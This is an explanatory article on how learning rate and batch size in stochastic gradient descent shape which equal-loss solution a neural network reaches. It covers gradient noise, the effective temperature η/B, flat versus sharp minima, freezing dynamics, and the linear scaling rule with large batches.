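# How learning rate and batch size select the solution a neural network reaches

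## What do learning rate and batch size control, and what is there to select?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The learning rate (η) sets how far the weights move at each update, and the batch size (B) sets how many examples are used to compute the direction of that move. Engineers mostly choose both for speed and stability. But a modern network can usually fit its training examples in many different ways, and these two settings may help determine which one training reaches.

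For example, suppose a training set contains pictures of coloured shapes with three labels. Every picture with label 1 shows a red square, every picture with label 2 a green ellipse, and every picture with label 3 a blue triangle. A network that detects only colour gets every label right, and so does a network that detects only shape. A picture such as a red triangle would distinguish the two networks, but the training set has none.

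### The update

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, averaged over examples. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. The gradient points uphill, so training steps the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a random batch of B examples and applies the rule

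θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t updates and gₜ for the gradient of the loss on the current batch. Plain gradient descent (GD) uses the whole training set at every step.

An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 pictures, an epoch takes 1,000 updates at a batch size of 50 and 100 updates at a batch size of 500. Raising the batch size while keeping the number of epochs fixed therefore also reduces the number of updates, which makes many simple comparisons between batch sizes hard to interpret.

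The learning rate seldom stays constant either. A schedule typically raises it from near zero over the early updates (warm-up) and lowers it later (decay), so "the learning rate" of a large training run usually means its peak value. Large models also tend to use variants of SGD. The most common, AdamW, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in their review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Results about plain SGD may not hold for AdamW.

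### Gradient noise

A batch gives only an estimate of the full gradient. In the toy case, a batch of two pictures may happen to hold two red squares. Its gradient improves the network's answer for red squares and takes no account of the other labels. The next batch errs in some other direction, and over all possible batches the errors cancel. So the batch gradient equals the full gradient plus noise with an average of zero:

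gₜ = ∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ

The covariance of the noise ξ is a matrix that records how strongly it varies along each direction in the space of weights. For batches drawn without replacement from a fixed set of N examples, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give an exact formula:

Cov(ξ) = (1/B) (1 − B/N) S

Here S is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The formula does not require the noise to be Gaussian. Because of the first factor, quadrupling the batch size cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the typical size of the error. The second factor matters only when the batch is a sizeable part of the data. For 50,000 examples, it is 0.99 with a batch of 500, 0.5 with a batch of 25,000, and zero with a batch of 50,000, where SGD is the same as GD. The second factor is always 1 if the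 sampler may draw the same example twice in a batch, as *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) shows algebraically, or if each batch consists of fresh data.

At a given point, batch size changes the size of the noise but not its shape. S describes the directions in which the examples' gradients differ most, which depend on the data and the current weights. The learning rate multiplies the whole update, including the noise, which is why Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, like many before them, call η/B an effective temperature.

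In the toy case, colour and shape agree in every picture, and so in every batch of any size. Small batches therefore provide no evidence about which of the two is the "right" feature. If the noise favours one detector over the other, it must do so because of how the two are positioned in weight space.

### Why there are so many solutions

An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. Counting equations shows why such solutions come in large families. A network with p weights and one output has p unknowns, and each training example adds one equation, which requires the output for that input to equal its target. Each equation typically removes one dimension from the set of allowed weights, so N examples leave p − N dimensions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves that for smooth networks and squared error,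 the weights with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension p − N. This holds for all but exceptional data sets, which an arbitrarily small change repairs. With ten outputs per example, the dimension is p − 10N, so a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples in ten classes would have a 500,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits.

The smallest case has two weights, a and b, and one training example. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The input and target are both 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). These pairs form a curve, whose dimension is one, the number of weights minus the number of training examples, as the theorem requires.

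Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss instead, which approaches zero without reaching it, so researchers count any weights whose loss is below some small threshold as a solution. With squared error, each example's gradient is zero wherever the fit is perfect, so S is zero and the noise vanishes at any batch size. Noise can therefore influence which solution the network reaches only before the fit is exact, or when something keeps it from becoming exact, such as wrong labels that the network cannot fit.

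### Curvature

Points on this surface have the same loss, but the loss rises faster around some than around others. For example, a network with a single weight could have two valleys in its loss, both reaching zero at the bottom. Near the bottom of each valley, the loss is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ, the second derivative, measures how tightly the valley curves. If λ is 1 in the wide valley and 100 in the narrow one, moving 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by about 0.005 in the wide valley and 0.5 in the narrow one.

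One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.03, the factor is 0.97 in the wide valley, so the weight moves slowly towards the floor. In the narrow valley the factor is −2, so each step overshoots to the other side and lands twice as far away. Gradient descent with the same learning rate can therefore settle in one valley and not in the other, even though both floors are equally low and there is no noise. The general condition for settling is η < 2/λ.

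With many weights, the Hessian replaces the single second derivative. It is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and a flat minimum is one where the sharpness is small. On the surface of perfect fits, most eigenvalues are zero because moving along the surface doesn't change the loss. Cooper shows that N eigenvalues are positive there and the other p − N are zero. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

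Those two points differ fiftyfold in sharpness, but they compute the same function, since both multiply the input by 1. So before asking which solution training selects, we have to define when two solutions count as different.

### What counts as a different solution

**Different weights can produce the same function.** Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes its weights but not its outputs. For a simple one-layer network with exactly as many hidden units as the task needs, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) counts n! isolated minima for n units, or 3,628,800 for ten units. With extra units, there are infinitely many minima. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), one extra neuron per layer is enough to join such equivalent minima into a single surface of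 zero loss.

In the toy case, two colour detectors may differ only in which hidden unit responds to red. If learning rate and batch size affected only which of these equivalent networks training reached, few people outside optimisation theory would be interested.

**Different functions, equal training loss.** The colour detector and the shape detector, for example, agree on every training picture but disagree on a red triangle. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar expected error on data like the training data. This is a problem when the predictors behave differently on other data.

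Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) turned the toy case into a real experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. Their training images showed symbols whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the trained networks on every combination of these cues. In this test, a network that detects only colour scores 100 per cent if colour defines the correct answer, and one third, the chance level for three classes, if shape does. They trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points. All three relied largely on colour, two of them almost exclusively, while the third also used some of the other cues.

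The experimenters suggest that the network learns colour because colour is simpler. A network of about 1,200 weights could learn the colour labels, whereas shape took about 17,600. They also found that the loss looked flatter around colour detectors than around orientation detectors, though their plots cover only two random directions and don't measure sharpness. Perhaps the most telling result is a path through the space of weights from a colour detector to an orientation detector, along which the training loss stays at practically zero even as the network changes from one to the other.

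Scimeca and colleagues did not set out to vary the optimiser's settings, so their study does not show that those settings matter. The preference for colour holds across architectures and starting points, and might be due entirely to colour's simplicity. (Experiments on spurious features, discussed later, do vary the learning rate and batch size.) The study does show how much room there is for selection at equal loss. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case with shape and texture. A small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) had perfect accuracy on images where texture matched shape, as in training, but 3.8 per cent accuracy where the two conflicted. Changing the order of the training data raised accuracy on the conflicting images to 64.3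 per cent.

**Two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods.** Two colour detectors could agree on every possible picture even if one compared the red, green and blue channels directly and the other matched each picture against three stored templates. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single image shows everything a network does. Users of a website had evolved one such network until it drew a skull, and the researchers trained another with conventional SGD to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the evolved network's hidden units divided the image into sensible parts, while the SGD network's hidden units were disorganised. The two search procedures differ far more than two learning rates do, so this is only evidence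 that the internals can vary.

Researchers can disagree about whether two trained networks run the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks trained to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59 (addition modulo 59). These networks place the numbers around a circle. The paper argues that some networks add two angles, as on a clock face, while others average the two points and read the answer from the slice of the disc where the average lands. Small changes in the architecture's settings seemed to switch a network from one method to the other. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined whole groups of neurons at once, including groups from the first paper's trained models, and found the same filled disc in both supposed types. They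 argue that both types run the same algorithm. A claim that training settings changed a network's algorithm therefore needs to state the level of description at which the change appears.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows mathematically how networks that compute the same function can differ internally. In a two-layer network without non-linearities, the output depends only on the product W₂W₁ of the two weight matrices. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, preserves this product but can change the hidden activity almost arbitrarily. The paper includes a perfectly accurate network whose hidden activity forms the shape of an elephant. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights rules out such solutions, because it forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task. Requiring low error on new data or robustness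 to noise in the inputs does not. This suggests that SGD might favor solutions robust to weight noise, because its own noise perturbs the weights. But the analysis covers all solutions regardless of how training finds them, and it does not show that SGD ends up at the robust ones.

### The question that final loss leaves open

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have judged optimisers too much by speed. The habit comes from convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl, so every sound method reaches the same bottom and only the time differs. Neural networks have many minima, and different methods can end in different ones. However, the paper's evidence concerns the type of optimiser, and a preference that comes from the training procedure (implicit regularisation) need not depend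 on the procedure's settings. For example, in linear regression with more weights than examples, SGD started from zero converges to the perfect fit with the smallest weights, although nothing in the loss favours small weights. It reaches that same solution for every batch size and for every learning rate at which it converges.

The question is whether two runs that differ only in learning rate or batch size, and reach the same loss, learn different functions or different algorithms, and whether anyone can predict which. We can't use the final training loss to distinguish the runs, since it is equal by construction. A held-out test set drawn from the same source helps little more, because it too would contain only red squares, green ellipses and blue triangles. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that a training objective leaves behaviour on shifted data open by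 definition, because it measures error only on data of the familiar kind. To distinguish the runs, we have to test them on new combinations, such as red triangles, or look inside the networks.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that ranking fine-tuned language models by validation loss agrees moderately to strongly with ranking them by the judged quality of their outputs. It also finds that, when runs have the same loss, a measure of flatness, the trace of the Fisher matrix, does not reliably predict which has better outputs.

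## In what sense is learning rate divided by batch size a temperature?

A physical system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). When T is low, the system stays close to the lowest energy, and when T is high, it spends most of its time in regions that contain many states, even if their energy is not the lowest. Under some simplifying assumptions, SGD behaves the same way, with the loss as the energy and η/B as the temperature. It then favours the deepest valleys of the loss when η/B is low and the broadest ones when η/B is high.

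### From steps to a differential equation

The derivation replaces SGD's separate steps with motion in continuous time. In *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*, Ohzeki (2026) does this by matching the mean and covariance of a single step. One step changes the weights by −η∇L − ηξ, where ξ is the gradient noise. This change has mean −η∇L and, if the batch is a small part of the training set, covariance η²S/B, where S is the covariance of single-example gradients.

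Now let each step take an amount of time η, so that k steps take a time kη. A stochastic differential equation has the form

dθ = b dt + A dW

The drift b gives the average direction of motion, and W is Brownian motion, a random jitter whose variance over any stretch of time equals the length of that stretch. Over a time η, the equation moves the weights by bη on average, with covariance AAᵀη. These match the SGD step if b = −∇L and AAᵀ = ηS/B, which gives

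dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) S^½ dW

The noise added over a fixed time depends on η/B, although the covariance of one step scales with η². If we halve the learning rate, each step adds a quarter as much variance, but covering the same time takes twice as many steps, so the total variance halves.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, point out that η and B enter this equation only through their ratio. The learning rate on its own controls only how coarsely SGD approximates the continuous motion. Two runs with the same ratio should therefore follow the same course when plotted against epochs. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with η = 0.001 and B = 128 had a learning curve much like that of one trained with η = 0.005 and B = 640. (The match fails at large batch sizes, for reasons discussed in the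 next section.)

Modeling gradient noise as Brownian motion assumes that the noise is Gaussian, but the gradients of single examples need not be. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) checked the gradient of one weight in an untrained network. Its distribution had two peaks across single images, but one slightly skewed peak across batches of 30. So the Gaussian approximation seems reasonable at ordinary batch sizes.

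### One valley

Suppose a single weight x sits in a valley with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, and single-example gradients have variance σ². The equation becomes

dx = −hx dt + √(ησ²/B) dW

The slope pulls x towards zero while the noise spreads it out. Let v be the variance of x. The pull shrinks v at a rate of 2hv, and the noise adds ησ²/B per unit of time. The variance stops changing when these are equal:

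v = ησ²/(2Bh)

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, solve the same problem for any number of weights. The covariance V of the weights satisfies HV + VH = (η/B)S, where H is the Hessian. For one weight, this becomes 2hv = ησ²/B.

The distribution of x is Gaussian, with density proportional to exp(−x²/(2v)). Substituting the value of v gives

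p(x) ∝ exp(−L(x)/T), where T = ησ²/(2B)

This has the same form as the physical law, and T is the Boltzmann temperature. T does not depend on the curvature, so it is the same in wide and narrow valleys, and in both the loss averages T/2 above its minimum. The result also holds for losses that aren't quadratic if the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points, because the downhill drift and the outward diffusion then cancel everywhere under this density. σ² is seldom known, so researchers usually call η/B itself the temperature.

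### Two valleys

The probability of finding the weight in a given valley is proportional to the area under exp(−L/T) across that valley. Near a floor with loss L₀ and curvature h, this curve is Gaussian and its area is exp(−L₀/T)·√(2πT/h). Dividing the area for a flat valley by the area for a sharp one gives the odds of ending in the flat one:

p_flat / p_sharp = √(h_sharp/h_flat) · exp(−(L_flat − L_sharp)/T)

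The square-root factor depends on the valleys' relative widths, and the exponential factor depends on their relative depths. With many weights, the determinants of the two Hessians replace the two curvatures. Jastrzębski and colleagues derive odds of this form, but the temperature in their printed formula is four times the value implied by their differential equation. This error changes the numerical odds but not their dependence on η/B.

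Suppose the flat valley has curvature 1 and a floor at loss 0.02, while the sharp valley has curvature 100 and a floor at loss zero. The odds of finding the weight in the flat valley are then 10·exp(−0.02/T). At T = 0.02 the odds are about 3.7, so the weight is in the flat valley 79 per cent of the time, even though that valley's floor is higher. At T = 0.005 the odds are 0.18, or 15 per cent of the time. The two valleys are equally likely at T ≈ 0.0087. Quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate would lower T from 0.02 to 0.005 and make the sharp valley more likely.

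If both floors had the same loss, however, the exponential would equal 1 and the odds would be 10 at every temperature. So among solutions of equal loss, this calculation predicts a preference for flat ones whose strength doesn't depend on η/B. This seriously limits its use in explaining how learning rate and batch size select between interpolating solutions, which all have zero loss.

The one-dimensional example also understates how much width matters. If the sharp valley were 100 times as curved in ten directions instead of one, the factor of 10 would become 10¹⁰, and the flat valley would be more probable at either temperature. Along a surface of perfect fits, the curvature is zero and the formula gives an infinite width, so the calculation must use the extent of the whole valley floor instead.

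Smith and Le reached the same trade-off through Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian evidence for a minimum is the total probability of the region around it, and its logarithm is, up to a constant,

−C − ½ Σ ln(hᵢ/λ)

where C is the summed loss including a penalty on large weights, the hᵢ are the curvatures and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards depth and the second rewards breadth. They propose leaving out curvatures below λ, which avoids the infinite widths.

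They argued that the gradient drives SGD towards deep minima and the noise towards broad ones, so some intermediate amount of noise should give the best test accuracy. To test this, they trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the ratio matters, but it doesn't show that runs reached each valley with the predicted odds, because the experiment measured accuracy and not which valley each run reached.

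Jastrzębski and colleagues directly measured the curvature of four-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Among the networks that reached about 100 per cent training accuracy, higher ratios of learning rate to batch size went with lower sharpness. The researchers also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10. With constant settings, it ended at a sharpness of 19.5 and a training loss of 0.056. With a batch size that alternated between a low and a high value, it ended at a sharpness of 9.0 and a loss of 0.057. They tuned the learning rate separately for each schedule, so batch size may not account for the whole difference. The settings thus seem to affect flatness even at nearly equal loss, which the equilibrium odds do not explain.

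### Noise that varies by direction and place

Deriving a single temperature requires isotropic noise, meaning noise that is equally strong in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the noise covariance in three small image classifiers and found that the noise was far from isotropic. The rank of the covariance was only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the number of weights, so there was almost no noise in the vast majority of directions.

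They assume that SGD settles into a unique steady distribution and write it as exp(−Φ/T), where T = η/(2B) and Φ depends on the network and the data but not on η or B. They prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic. When the noise is not isotropic, η/B can still act as a temperature, but for Φ instead of the loss, and the minima of Φ need not be minima of the loss.

The motion also differs from that at thermal equilibrium, where every movement is as common as its reverse. With uneven noise, Chaudhari and Soatto predict that the weights tend to circulate along closed loops. To look for these loops, they trained a small network for 100,000 epochs and recorded its weights after each one. The weights oscillated slowly and stayed correlated for much longer than they would under Brownian motion.

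Noise also tends to be strongest where the loss curves most. If its variance is proportional to curvature, σ² = ch for some constant c, then the temperature in a valley is ηch/(2B), and a valley with 100 times the curvature has 100 times the temperature. Jastrzębski and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the noise covariance S equals the Hessian, and calculated that the average loss in a valley whose minimum loss is zero is η/(4B) times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. At a given η/B, a run would therefore have a higher average loss in a sharp valley than in a flat one.

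But S does not equal the Hessian in practice. The usual argument that it does requires the network's predicted probabilities to match the labels exactly. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that with fixed labels and cross-entropy loss, this would require infinitely large weights. They compared noise and curvature direction by direction within single layers and found that the noise grew roughly as a power of the curvature. The exponent was between 1 and 2, close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy. So sharp valleys probably are hotter, by an amount that depends on the loss function and the layer.

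The evidence on whether the noise changes during training is mixed. Chaudhari and Soatto found almost the same spectrum of noise strengths after 20, 40 and 100 per cent of training. Yet the noise can't stay constant in a network that reaches a perfect fit, because it vanishes there. Batch normalisation adds another complication. This common kind of layer rescales signals using averages over the batch, so each example's gradient depends on which other examples are in the batch. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) notes that this breaks Smith and Le's analysis.

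### Small steps and long waits

For a quadratic valley we can calculate how much error the continuous approximation introduces. One real step multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²σ²/B, so the variance settles where v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ²/B. The solution is

v = ησ²/(2Bh) · 1/(1 − ηh/2)

The second factor corrects for finite steps. With η = 0.03, it is 1.015 in a valley of curvature 1, so the differential equation is nearly exact there. At curvature 60 it is 10, and it becomes infinite at h = 2/η, about 67, where gradient descent stops converging. Large steps therefore raise the temperature more in sharp valleys than in flat ones, even if the noise is isotropic, and η/B alone no longer determines the outcome. For this reason, *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) restricts the rule to learning rates far below a critical value set by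 the curvature. In Smith and Le's experiment, the best achievable accuracy held steady up to a learning rate of about 3 and then fell quickly.

The two-valley odds also assume that the run has had time to cross between the valleys many times. The typical wait before a crossing grows as exp(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the barrier above the valley floor. If the barrier in the example is 0.1 above the floor of the sharp valley, the exponential is about 150 at T = 0.02 and about 485 million at T = 0.005. At the lower temperature, a run that entered the flat valley first would almost certainly still be there when training stopped, even though the equilibrium odds favour the sharp one.

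Jastrzębski and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation needs exponentially long times and is too restrictive to apply directly to practical training. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) also uses η/B as an effective temperature, but treats networks in training as non-equilibrium systems because they are still moving away from their random starting point.

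### Measuring the temperature

Instead of deriving a temperature from assumptions about the noise, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tried to measure one. In physics, a system at fixed temperature and volume minimises its free energy,

F = U − T × entropy

where U is the average energy and the entropy measures how widely the system spreads over its states. With the loss as the energy, this is another way to express the trade-off between depth and width. For a one-dimensional valley, the free energy is L₀ + ½T ln h plus a constant that is the same for every valley. In the earlier example, at T = 0.02 this is 0.020 for the flat valley and 0.046 for the sharp one, so the flat valley wins. At T = 0.005 the values are 0.020 and 0.012, and the sharp valley wins.

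They hypothesise that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises F at a temperature that rises with the learning rate. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at many fixed learning rates, with a batch size of 128, for 1.6 million steps. At each rate they recorded the average loss and estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 weight vectors along the run. They then calculated the temperature as the change in loss divided by the change in entropy between neighbouring learning rates.

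In a network too small to fit all the training data, this temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. A larger network did the same at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its temperature decayed towards zero during training because the gradient noise faded as the network approached a perfect fit. A network that can fit its training data perfectly may therefore have no lasting temperature, even though η/B stays constant.

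This supports the thermodynamic description of how SGD hovers at a given loss, but it's weaker evidence about which solution SGD reaches. The method sets T so that F is at its minimum, so the experiments test only whether such a temperature exists and rises with η. The batch size was never varied. Each entropy estimate comes from a stretch of a single run, so it measures how far the weights wander, not which of several valleys a run would end up in.

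A related account adds weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, study networks whose output doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Networks with normalisation layers approximately have this property. In a network that has it exactly, only the direction of the weight vector affects the loss, and a step of a given size changes that direction less when the vector is longer.

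The length of the vector depends on a balance. In such networks the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. For isotropic noise, the length r settles where r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ). Here d is the number of weights, λ is now the weight-decay coefficient and σ² is the noise variance of the whole batch gradient, so it already contains the factor 1/B. The temperature that governs the direction is ησ²/(2r²), and substituting the settled length gives

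T = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1)))

Doubling the weight decay therefore raises the temperature as much as doubling the learning rate. Because of the square root, quadrupling η/B only doubles the temperature. If we treat λ as pressure p and r²/2 as volume V, the balance becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2.

The researchers tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, narrowed to 43,692 weights to stop it from interpolating the data. The length of the weight vector matched the formula except at large learning rates and weight decays. A thermodynamic relation between the effects of the two settings on the entropy held to within about 3 per cent. But σ² changed with the settings, and at the strongest weight decay, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.3 lowered the temperature. So we can't always calculate the temperature from the settings alone, or even be sure that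 a higher learning rate raises it.

### Freezing before equilibrium

If most runs stop before they reach equilibrium, the time at which they stop crossing between valleys may matter more than the equilibrium odds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that time in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a small network on MNIST with SGD and, at many points during the run, copied the network and continued training the copy with GD. Without noise, each copy slid to the bottom of the valley it was in.

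They measured the similarity between two of the resulting networks as the number of test images that both misclassified, divided by the number that at least one misclassified. Unlike a comparison of weights, this measure doesn't change when the hidden units are reordered.

With η = 0.05 and B = 50, copies that branched off early could end up as quite different networks. Those that branched off later reached flatter solutions with lower test loss. Flatness in this study is the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Copies that branched off after what the researchers call the freezing time all made nearly the same mistakes. Under most settings, freezing occurred by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

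They then repeated the measurement for learning rates η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same starting weights. The freezing time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by η, rose with η/B. Runs with more noise also ended farther apart in weight space and in flatter regions, but test accuracy hardly varied.

Equilibrium theory would not predict that more noise leads to flatter solutions at equal depth, and if the noise is proportional to curvature, it predicts that more noise weakens the preference for flat ones. Suppose two valleys are equally deep, with a barrier 0.1 above both floors, and the temperature is 0.01 in the flat valley and 0.02 in the sharp one. The time to leave contains a factor of exp(10) for the flat valley and exp(5) for the sharp one, which favours the flat valley by a factor of about 150. Doubling η/B doubles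 both temperatures, which makes both valleys easier to leave and cuts the flat valley's advantage to exp(2.5), or about 12.

Yang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simulated landscape that has two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises. The bias toward the flatter valley grows, while crossings between the valleys become rarer and finally stop. Stronger noise weakens the bias at any given stage, but it also lets crossings continue until a later stage, when the bias is stronger. In the simulations this delay had the larger effect, so runs with more noise ended in the flatter valley more often.

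The rising barrier is an assumption of the model, so the simulations show that the mechanism could work, not that it operates in real networks. The experiment on the trained network is more direct, but it varied the learning rate as well as the batch size, and a large learning rate can make sharp valleys unstable without any noise. Flatness is also an imperfect measure, because part of its increase after branching comes from weights shifting between layers without changing the function. Comparing mistakes avoids this problem and shows that SGD was still moving between different functions before it froze.

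If the freezing account is right, the value of η/B matters most early in training, before the weights become confined to one valley. Lowering the ratio after that would let them settle closer to the valley's floor without moving them to a different valley. This fits an observation by Keskar and colleagues, cited by Smith and Le, that noise helps most at the start of training.

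## When can batch size be traded for learning rate?

Up to a point, multiplying the learning rate η and the batch size B by the same factor cuts the number of updates without changing the result. This is useful because many processors can share a large batch, whereas updates have to happen one after another. Beyond that point, the ratio η/B alone doesn't determine the course of training, and two runs with the same ratio can end at different solutions.

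### Many small steps or one large step

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, compare k steps on batches of size B with one step on a single batch that pools the same kB examples. The k small steps give

θₜ₊ₖ = θₜ − η (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₖ₋₁)

where each gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the weights that the previous steps have reached. One step on the pooled batch with learning rate η′ gives

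θ′ = θₜ − (η′/k) (g′₀ + g′₁ + … + g′ₖ₋₁)

where each g′ⱼ is the gradient of the same batch j at the starting weights θₜ. If the gradients hardly change over the k steps, the two results agree when η′ = kη. This is the linear scaling rule: multiplying the batch size by k calls for multiplying the learning rate by k.

The noise added over a given stretch of training also matches, because it depends only on η/B, which is the same in both cases.

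The approximation fails when the gradients change over the k steps. With η = 0.003 and k = 8, eight small steps in a valley of curvature 1 multiply the distance from the bottom by about 0.976, as does one step eight times as large. In a valley of curvature 100, the eight small steps shrink the distance to 6 per cent of its starting value, but the large step multiplies it by −1.4, so the weight overshoots and ends up farther from the bottom. The rule can therefore fail in sharp directions even when it holds in flat ones, and it certainly fails once kη exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the curvature.

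### The rule on real images

Goyal and colleagues tested the rule by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Every run lasted 90 epochs, so runs with a batch size of 8,192 made 1/32 as many updates as runs with a batch size of 256.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
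| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square root) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear) | constant low rate, 5 epochs | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear) | gradual, 5 epochs | 23.74% |

Linear scaling with gradual warm-up nearly matched the small batch. Warm-up helps because the approximation behind linear scaling is worst at the start, when the weights, and so the gradients, change fastest. After about 20 epochs, the training curves of the two runs matched closely. The two networks worked equally well as starting points for an object detector, which is some evidence that they had learned equally good features. Training took one hour with 256 processors, compared with 29 hours with eight.

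At a batch size of 16,384 the error rose to 24.79 per cent, and training diverged above 65,536. A training set five times as large, with more classes, did not noticeably change the limit.

Raising the batch size during training can also replace the usual staged cuts in learning rate, since both lower η/B. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three schedules. One divided the learning rate by five at each stage, one multiplied the batch size by five instead, and one mixed the two methods. The three training curves were almost identical when plotted against epochs. The first schedule took about 80,000 updates and reached 94.3 per cent test accuracy, while the second took about 29,000 and reached 94.4 per cent. Starting with the learning rate and batch size both five times as high took fewer than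 6,500 updates and reached 94.5 per cent.

They stopped raising the batch size at about a tenth of the training set, because the noise formula simplifies to η/B only when the batch is much smaller than the data. They also tried raising momentum and batch size together. Momentum moves the weights along a running sum of past gradients, in which older gradients are multiplied by a factor m at each step. This makes the effective learning rate η/(1 − m). Raising m from 0.9 to 0.98, with a matching increase in batch size, cut the number of updates to below 2,500 but lowered accuracy to 93.3 per cent, probably because the running sum was slow to build up and old gradients were slow to fade from it.

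These experiments show that the runs learned equally fast and equally well. They don't show that the runs learned the same function.

### Where larger batches stop saving steps

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 networks on 35 workloads to find the limits of large batches. Each workload combined a network, a data set and a training algorithm. They retuned the learning rate for each batch size, and usually the momentum and the schedule too, then counted the updates needed to reach a target validation error.

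In every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed. Then each doubling saved less, and eventually it saved nothing. The point where savings stop being proportional is one meaning of the critical batch size, B*. This point varied greatly between workloads and was higher with momentum. The best learning rate didn't consistently follow the linear rule or any other simple rule.

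Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches necessarily worsen test performance. They argue that earlier disagreements came largely from differences in tuning and in training budgets, such as a fixed number of epochs, which favours small batches. Smith and Le held the learning rate fixed in the experiments where they found a best batch size, so a larger batch also meant a lower temperature. Their result is compatible with large batches doing equally well when the learning rate rises too.

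### A batch size for a given temperature

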